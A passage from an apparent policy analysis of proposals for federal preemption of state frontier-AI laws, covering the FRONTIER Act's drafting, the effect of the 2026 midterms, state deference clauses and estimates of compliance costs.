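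The preemption section has two drafting problems. First, states may not "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations". The word "enforce" suggests that existing laws would be preempted, but California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new, and the bill does not define "new". Second, the section has no start date of its own, so it would normally apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have at least a year to publish a federal safety framework and arrange an audit. If existing state laws were preempted, California would lose a requirement already in force before its federal replacement began.

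### After the November 2026 elections

In September 2026, Congress was still far from agreeing on AI regulation and Trump still opposed it, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) predicts a tougher law in early 2027, with mandatory testing, federal approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption than in the FRONTIER Act. Hashim bases this partly on the size of the Democratic victory, which he put at up to 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats on the morning after the vote. With 56 senators, Democrats would need only four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

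That forecast looks too confident about the timing. Trump can veto any bill, as *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) notes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even on Hashim's highest counts, Democrats would be 11 senators and 29 representatives short. Hashim thinks Trump may sign such a bill after his party's losses, but concedes that nothing about Trump is certain.

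Democrats are also divided. Bracy reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to curb the development of superintelligence, while Representative Scott Peters, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, has called the debate "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". Frank Pallone, who is in line to lead the House committee mainly responsible for AI bills, has promised to rein in large technology companies. Manny Rutinel, a main author of Colorado's original AI act, won a House seat and may join that committee. Neither Pallone nor Rutinel is likely to give up state laws without substantial concessions.

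On 19 November a bipartisan group of other members released an outline of broader safety legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Smith expects the patchwork to outlast the elections, even if they bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). The bills so far support that view, since both would leave most state AI laws in place.

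### How a state can defer to a federal standard

California, New York and Illinois have prepared for a federal standard with clauses in their frontier AI laws that let a developer comply with an equivalent or stricter federal requirement instead of the state's own. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* explains that the three clauses work in much the same way. A state agency decides which federal laws, regulations or guidance qualify, and a developer then files a declaration that it will follow the federal version. After that, the developer meets the state's requirement by complying with the federal one, and any breach of the federal requirement also violates state law.

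Suppose a federal agency published guidance asking developers to report critical safety incidents within five days. California could accept the guidance because it allows fifteen days for most incidents. Illinois could not, because it allows only 72 hours, and developers would still have to report to the state within that time. If the guidance said 48 hours and asked for similar information, both states could accept it. A developer would then file a declaration in each state and afterwards send a single report to the federal agency.

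State enforcement could give federal guidance more force than it has on its own. Federal officials cannot fine a company for ignoring voluntary guidance, but Illinois could penalize a developer that chose to rely on it and then missed the 48-hour deadline. In June 2026, Trump set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported. If those reviews produced a standard that addressed the same matters as a state duty, a state could make it binding in the same way.

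The clauses that let states accept a federal standard resemble Pennsylvania's equivalence test for out-of-state licences. They share its weakness, because officials must judge equivalence and may reach different answers. California's and New York's clauses cover only incident reports, while Illinois's also covers safety frameworks and audits. The states have nothing to accept until a suitable federal standard exists.

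The main advantage of these clauses is that protection never lapses. A developer follows the state's rule until a federal one is ready, and California can withdraw its acceptance if the federal rule later becomes too weak. The clauses may also help the state laws withstand legal challenges. When Congress does not say whether it is overriding state law, judges ask whether the two conflict, and Morrison Foerster's lawyers expect the clauses to make a conflict harder to find. The clauses would not preserve a state duty that Congress had expressly overridden.

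### What the cost estimates measure

Supporters of a national rule say that fifty sets of rules waste money. Their best-known figure comes from data privacy. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated that fifty state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, with small businesses bearing at least $200 billion of that.

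The figure would apply if all fifty states had passed such laws, but only about twenty have. Adding up states' costs can also count the same work more than once. In the earlier example, the costs of the three states' rules add up to 17, but the developer paid only 12 by building one version to A's rule. If the states required different forms and notices, the developer's total would be closer to 17.

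In 2024, California's privacy regulator estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits would cost the state's businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. Business groups cited the estimate in opposing the rules. After the regulator narrowed them in 2025, its estimate fell to about $1.2 billion. The regulator had reason to be careful, since state law required the analysis and opponents were certain to examine it. But the estimate covers the cost of one state's rules, and a federal law with the same duties would cost those businesses nearly as much, because preemption saves only the expense of complying with several versions.

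Opponents of preemption have mostly counted laws rather than estimated dollar amounts. Haykel's paper lists laws that the 2025 ban would endanger, and the Institute for Family Studies counted the few laws from 2025 that regulate AI companies directly. These counts address the claim that companies face a thousand new laws a year, but they do not measure how much harm the laws prevent, which a fair comparison would need.

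A single national rule would probably save frontier developers little. Even if complying with three state laws cost a developer $1 million a year more than complying with one, the difference would be 0.2 per cent of the $500 million in revenue at which most of Illinois's duties begin. A startup that sells hiring software in twelve states has more reason to complain, but the FRONTIER Act would not help it because the act leaves state hiring laws in place.

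### One rule or many

The sponsors' better argument is that a federal rule would protect people in every state. Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough", since developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. A federal rule would also address the objection that California's legislature sets standards for Ohioans, because Ohioans elect members of Congress. It would cover models that developers use only internally, over which Illinois's authority is doubtful. Federal agencies also have knowledge about weapons that a state emergency office lacks.

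The risk of conflicting duties is a weaker reason to act now, because the three frontier laws do not yet conflict. American developers have continued to lead while states passed these laws, although Representative Erin Houchin has warned that a patchwork of state laws would make America fall behind China.

The case against preemption is that states can act when Congress does not. Carson argues that state legislators have stepped in on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. An Ohioan who objects to California's influence has no federal protection, so removing California's law would leave that person with less protection and no more say over the rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who also opposes preemption, suggests a sensible test, which is that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The 2025 ban failed this test. The FRONTIER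 Act would come close to passing it for catastrophic risk if the bill were amended to close the gap of up to a year.

States can also learn from each other's experiments, but some laws make better experiments than others. Colorado can learn from Utah's prescription pilots because patients in Colorado are not part of them and can serve as a comparison. Frontier AI laws are poor experiments because if a developer follows California's rules everywhere, there is no unprotected group to compare against.

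The case for one national rule is therefore strongest for the testing of frontier models, which developers cannot vary by state and which three states already regulate in nearly the same way. It is much weaker for hiring, therapy and prescribing, where the location of the people affected is known and states disagree about what they want. The health precedents also suggest that national oversight should be in place by the time it replaces state rules. The VA already employed and supervised its clinicians when it overrode state licensing, and Australia had its national boards and agency ready on the day the old boards closed.
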